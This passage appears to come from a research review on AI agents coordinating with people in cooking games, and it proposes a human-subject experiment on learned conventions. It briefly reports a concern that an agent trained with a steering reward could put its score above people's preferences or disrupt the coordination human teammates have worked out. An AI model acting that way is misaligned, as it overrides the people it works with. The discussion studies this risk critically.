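In an experiment with 51 people, this robot's teams performed significantly better than teams whose robot always followed the person's preference, and people's trust in it remained high. The robot planned from a model of people instead of learning by reinforcement, but the experiment is good evidence that people will accept some steering from a machine that also gives way. The penalty for disagreement was essential because only the robot could move the arm, so a robot that planned only for the task would have ignored the joystick. In Overcooked, an agent that ignores its partner usually scores lower, so it has some reason to cooperate, but only as far as its score depends on the partner.

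A human study for *CooT* (2025) also supports adapting to the person. In it, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. Half of them preferred the agent that adjusts its play to what it has seen of its partner, twice the share expected by chance, and many noticed that it improved as they played. The study didn't compare agents that follow the person with agents that steer them, so it supports responding to the person more than deferring to them.

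The strongest reason for an agent to follow a person's lead is that people may want something the score doesn't measure. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice but a person wants to cook tomato soup. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play spoils the person's plan because its practice partners all made onion soup. The paper argues that an assistant should adapt to the person's preference even though the team will score lower.

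An agent could still offer an onion once, in case the person hadn't thought of it, and switch to tomatoes if they ignored it. Sheng and Paleja's steering reward doesn't encourage this restraint, because it rises when play starts to resemble that of a high-scoring practice team, whether or not the people in the kitchen want to work that way. Sheng and Paleja warn that such an agent could put the score above people's preferences, or disrupt the coordination that two human teammates have already worked out.

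## How to test whether a learned convention helps or hinders people

Sheng and Paleja's human study couldn't isolate the effect of the influence reward, and many other human studies have similar limitations. This section proposes an experiment that combines methods researchers have mostly used separately and would address several of these limitations at once. The numbers are planning assumptions or made-up examples unless they come from a named study.

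The task is a two-player cooking game set in a narrow loop like Coordination Ring, where both cooks have to go round in the same direction. People can see which way the agent is going, so they have a fair chance of learning its habits. Researchers could then repeat the experiment in a kitchen where only the agent sees the recipe, to see whether the result changes when people have to work out the agent's signals.

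### Six kinds of agent

Each agent learns from the task reward alone, the task reward plus an influence reward, or the task reward plus an expectation reward. It trains either with copies of itself or with a varied population of partners, which makes six kinds of agent. All six get the same network, amount of training and tuning effort. When there is an added reward, the agent that people play with must itself be trained on it, unlike the final agent in Sheng and Paleja's method.

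Suppose people serve the following numbers of dishes per round with four of the six kinds.

| Training partners | Task reward only | With influence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 4 | 6 |
| Varied population | 8 | 8 |

Researchers who had only the first row would conclude that rewarding influence helps people. The second row suggests that the reward may instead have helped by pushing agents into a wider range of situations, which varied partners would have done anyway. To test whether influence itself matters, researchers could give some agents the same bonuses at randomly shuffled moments. If people do equally well with those agents, something other than influence caused the improvement.

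Each kind of agent needs many training runs, because runs that differ only in seed can produce different conventions. Each run with varied partners also needs its own population of partners. Agents that practised with the same partners may share habits, so twenty of them would not give twenty independent results.

### Equal skill without the convention

Private conventions can raise an agent's score when it plays with its own copy. Researchers can measure skill better by counting the dishes the agent serves while its partner stands still and the dishes it serves with a partner trained to suit it. They can save versions of each agent throughout training and pick ones whose scores match on both measures.

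The agent's speed should also match a person's. In the human study for *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, agents acted only as often as people can. Even at human speed, an agent that can run the kitchen alone may make it hard to see what people learn, which McDonald and Gonzalez suspected had happened in Cramped Room. The test should therefore use a kitchen where a cook working alone can serve only a few soups.

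If the left half of a kitchen mirrors the right, testers can make two versions of an agent that differ only in their left-right habits. A program swaps left and right in everything the agent sees and does, so an agent that walked clockwise now walks anticlockwise with exactly the same skill. If people score more with one version than the other, the difference must come from how well the agent's left-right habits fit theirs.

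Mirroring an agent also provides an equally skilled partner without a lasting convention. For one group of people, the program randomly picks the original agent or its mirror image before each round, with equal probability. A second group meets a consistent agent, which is always the original for half of them and always the mirror image for the rest. In the first round, the two groups should do equally well on average. If people with a consistent agent do better in later rounds, the likely reason is that they know what to expect.

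### What people learn, and about whom

Participants first practise alone until they can make soup reliably, so that later improvement is less likely to come from learning the controls. Each person then plays ten one-minute rounds with one agent and ten with another that differs only in its reward, with the order of the two agents chosen at random. Habits from the first ten rounds may carry over, so the researchers should also compare the agents using only each person's first ten rounds.

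Other participants, chosen at random, follow the same schedule with a human partner. Random assignment avoids a weakness in McDonald and Gonzalez's demonstration, for which they recruited the human pairs separately. Their software can already run both kinds of game in a web browser. They sent human pairs to a real waiting room and everyone else to a simulated one, so that participants couldn't tell from the wait whether their partner was human.

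Rising scores show that people are learning, but not whether what they learn applies only to this agent. After the twentieth round, half the participants therefore play five more rounds with a replacement agent, which was trained the same way from a different random seed and has a different convention. The rest keep their original agent. All participants see the same message saying that their partner may have changed.

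Suppose scores with the second agent rise from 4 dishes to 7, then fall to 5 after that agent is replaced, while people who keep their agent stay at 7. About two of the three extra dishes then depended on that particular agent, and the third came from skills that carry over to the new one. Part of the fall could be interference from old habits, as when a driver abroad keeps drifting to the wrong side of the road. If beginners serve more dishes with the replacement than people who have just switched to it, there is probably some interference. Replacing an agent with a mirror image that travels in the opposite direction would show how much of the fall comes from the change of direction.

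Researchers can tell half the participants what the convention is, to find out whether people do badly because they don't know it or because the convention itself is bad. Before starting, this half reads, for example, that their partner always walks clockwise and fills only the top pot. The other half reads a text of the same length about the kitchen. If informed people do well and the rest do badly, the convention is workable but hard to guess. If informed people do badly too, the convention may demand faster reactions or a better memory than they have, or it may be awkward.

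The researchers have to describe the convention correctly, which may be hard when it exists only in a neural network's behavior. They can test a description by writing a simple program that follows it and pairing that program with the agent. If the two cook well together, the description probably covers what a partner needs to know. People may still find the description hard to use, just as a written account of the H-Group conventions did little to help DeepSeek-R1 in three-player Hanabi.

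A few rounds start from positions that people created in earlier games, such as plates lying on several counters. The agent plays from these positions both with a person and with a copy of itself, which shares its conventions. If both teams get stuck, clashing conventions can't be the reason. If only the team with a person does badly, a clash is more likely, though the person's mistakes could also be the cause.

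### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Dishes served per round | A strong agent may do most of the work |
| Waiting | Seconds a cook stands still while there is a useful job to do | Standing aside can be the right move |
| Collisions | Blocked moves per minute | A cook who does nothing rarely collides |
| Interdependence | Handovers that end in a served soup | Some help involves no object |
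| Ratings | Agreement with statements about the partner | People may rate a partner well because they scored well |
| Partner choice | Whether people keep the agent or play alone in a final paid round | Playing alone may pay better |
| Prediction | Guesses about the agent's next move during pauses | Pauses may change how people play |

Researchers should name the score as the main measure before they start, because each of the seven measures is another chance of a lucky result. Kang and colleagues counted blocked moves per delivery, but the number of blocked moves per minute depends less on the score.

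Siu and colleagues provide tested wording for ratings. Their participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions", and later which of their two partners was more predictable. Their button for questionable moves is also worth copying. In the human study for *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), every participant directly compared three unnamed agents by ranking them.

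### Measuring predictability at a road crossing

A rating shows whether a partner seemed predictable, but *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured predictability from the play itself. In the game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, on paths that cross. They can change speed but not direction. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, until those points run out. Whoever crosses first gains 50. In a collision, the driver ends up with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

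Ninety-six people played in groups of three, with a scripted player as the fourth, and produced 3,456 games between two humans. They didn't know whether they were facing a person or the script. Yang and colleagues then trained a network on these games to look at the last second of play and estimate the probability of each possible outcome: the pedestrian crosses first, the car crosses first, or they collide. The uncertainty at that moment is

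entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of an outcome and the sum runs over all three. If the outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If their probabilities are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, it is 0.54 bits. In the highest-scoring games, entropy fell quickly because one player soon made way for the other. In games that ended in a collision, it stayed high until late on. The researchers added up the entropy over each game and drew the line between the best games and the rest at a total of 5.27.

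That threshold would not transfer to a kitchen. Total entropy grows with the length of the game, so a slow game can exceed 5.27 without being especially uncertain at any moment. Yang and colleagues also flatten the network's probabilities before calculating entropy, which raises the result. A new study would have to train its own network on games between people and divide the total by the playing time. Even then, a person might be unsure at moments when the network's forecasts have low entropy.

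The researchers turned their findings into three rules: make the outcome clear early, give way if the other player is pushing ahead and push ahead if they are giving way, and let the player in the better position go first. They added these rules to the instructions for five language models and tested the models on 6,924 moments from the recorded games. In each test, a model controlled one player for two seconds while the other repeated a person's recorded movements. The tests were this short because the recorded player couldn't react to the model, which would soon make the scene unrealistic. With the rules, three of the five models had a lower estimated risk of collision than the people they replaced and were just as likely to cross first.

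Language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to imitate one model's decisions under four sets of instructions. Twenty-four new people each played 72 games with these networks. When they played with the network that imitated the model following the three rules, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the network that imitated the model without special instructions, and 43% higher than the average for two people in the first experiment. People's own scores were also highest with this network, averaging 68 points.

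The gain over human pairs may not be entirely due to the rules. The two experiments had different participants, and in the first the researchers paid people according to how they ranked against one another, which gave them a reason not to give way. The combined score was only 12% higher than with a network whose model had learned from its instructions only to avoid collisions, so much of the fourfold gain probably came from crashing less. The researchers trained just one network for each set of instructions, and a network from another training run might have behaved differently.

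The study also shows that replays can miss a rule's benefit. In the replay tests, the rule about position sometimes added nothing to the other two. But when the small networks played with their own copies, those without this rule scored lower, because two identical players need a way to decide which goes first or they can deadlock. This can't happen with a recorded partner, which never changes course.

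Yang and colleagues also tried the rules as an intrinsic reward. One reinforcement learning agent learned from task rewards. Another also lost reward when total entropy rose above 5.27 or when both players pushed ahead or both held back, and gained reward when the pair's combined prospects improved. By the end of training, the estimated risk of collision was about 0.15 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also doubled the second agent's penalty for risking a collision. Both agents played only with machines. A similar reward would suit the proposed experiment because it uses forecasts from a network trained on human games, while ELIGN uses forecasts from the agents themselves.

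### Asking people what comes next

Asking people is the most direct way to find out whether they can predict an agent. The experimenter freezes the game at random moments and shows a question on the screen. To test whether the agent is predictable, the experimenter tells people which object it will pick up next and asks which way it will walk. To test whether it is legible, the experimenter asks people which object it will pick up next. The game then continues without revealing the answer.

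Raw accuracy would flatter an agent that hardly moves. If an agent stands still 60% of the time, someone who always guesses "still" will be right 60% of the time. A fairer measure is

(accuracy − accuracy of the commonest answer) / (1 − accuracy of the commonest answer)

Always giving the most common answer is right 60% of the time with this agent and scores 0, while being right every time scores 1. A person who is right 70% of the time scores (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. If the score rises over ten rounds but the number of dishes doesn't, people have learned the agent's habits without being able to use them. Pauses may also lead people to watch their partner more closely, so only half the participants should have them.

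### How many people, and how many seeds

Suppose the influence reward adds half a dish per round on average, and the size of this gain varies between people with a standard deviation of one dish. The effect is then d = 0.5 standard deviations. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each person plays with both agents, the number of people needed is roughly

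n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / d]² = (2.8 / 0.5)² ≈ 31

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. A correction for small samples raises this to about 34.

This assumes that every person provides independent evidence, which isn't true if several people play with the same agents. If one training run happens to produce an agent that blocks the corridor, everyone who meets it will do badly. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of people who met agents from the same seed, and m the number of people per seed. A study with N people then carries about as much information as

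N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent people. With 40 people, five seeds and a correlation of 0.2, each seed has eight people, and the result is 40 / 2.4, or about 17. Such a study would miss a real effect of half a standard deviation about half the time.

| People | Seeds | People per seed | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| 200 | 5 | 40 | 23 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 25 |
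| 40 | 20 | 2 | 33 |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 50 |

With five training seeds and a correlation of 0.2 between the results of people who play with the same agent, even an unlimited number of people would provide no more information than 25 independent participants. Another training run needs only computer time, so it makes sense to train many agents and have just a few people play with each. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess that a pilot study would have to replace with an estimate.

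The proposed experiment makes four main comparisons, one for each of the two bonuses with each set of training partners. Reducing the risk of a false alarm to 1.25% in each comparison keeps the overall risk at about 5%, but raises the number needed from 34 to about 48. Eighty people spread over 20 seeds would be enough for one comparison, so all four would need 320 people, plus the human pairs. That is a large study, but Siu and colleagues analysed results from 241 people. The experiment could still miss a modest difference in how much a bonus helps with each set of training partners. The two effects would have to differ by about 0.56 standard deviations to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

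Some participants will also drop out or stop paying attention. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an online study with 119 people that removed anyone who was inactive or failed a trick question. The reported statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of two of the ratings. If a new study kept the same share of people as the score analysis, researchers would need to recruit about 440 to end up with 320.

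### What a human proxy can replace

A human proxy can play thousands of games overnight, so researchers can use one before such an experiment to choose the weight β, find agents that freeze in ordinary situations and rehearse the analysis. But a proxy with a fixed policy can't learn a convention over ten rounds, benefit from reading a description of it or come to prefer cooking alone.

Agents may rank differently when tested with a proxy for human players than when tested with people. Biswas and colleagues tested the same four Overcooked agents both ways, and the average scores were very different.

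| Agent | Counter Circuit: proxy | Counter Circuit: people | Forced Coordination: proxy | Forced Coordination: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

In Counter Circuit, a researcher relying on the proxy would have chosen HSP and ranked COLE joint last, but people scored highest with COLE. The proxy also scored higher with every agent than people did, probably because it had more practice, since almost two-thirds of the participants had never played the game.

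A better proxy would narrow the gap. Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi proxies played 50,000 games with copies of themselves, and two measures of their behaviour nearly matched those from the human records. This suggests that the proxies' general style is realistic, but the partners in each game had the same habits. The games don't show whether the proxies would react as people do to a partner whose hints make no sense, which matters more for this experiment.

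Measurements taken only among machines have similar limits. In Siu and colleagues' study, the best predictor of people's teamwork ratings was how closely one player's move was linked to the next player's. It explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, but only 11% when the bot that moved at random was excluded.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* builds practice partners from known limits on human perception and movement. According to the 2026 paper, these partners behave in roughly the same range of ways as real players but vary less. Its planned human study will test whether agents rank the same with people as in cross-play.

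### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| People do increasingly better with a consistent agent than with one that changes direction at random | The convention helps once people know it |
| People do worse with an agent than with its mirror image, even after reading about its habits | This particular convention hinders them |
| Informed people do well and the others do badly | The convention is usable but hard to guess |
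| Scores fall after the seed swap, but not for people who keep their agent | People had learned something specific to the first agent |
| The agent gets stuck from unfamiliar starts, even with its own copy | The agent lacks robustness |
| A bonus raises people's scores with both sets of training partners | The bonus helps, and varied partners don't replace it |

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a convention or a bonus has no effect. Before the experiment, the researchers should choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as half a dish per round. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 0.3 dishes, they can rule out an effect of that size. If it runs from −1.5 to 1.8, the convention could still help or hinder people by well over half a dish per round.

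The measures may also disagree. If people serve more dishes with an agent but choose to cook alone in the final round, the agent has raised their score, but they don't want it as a partner. The researchers should report both results, because averaging them would hide the conflict.
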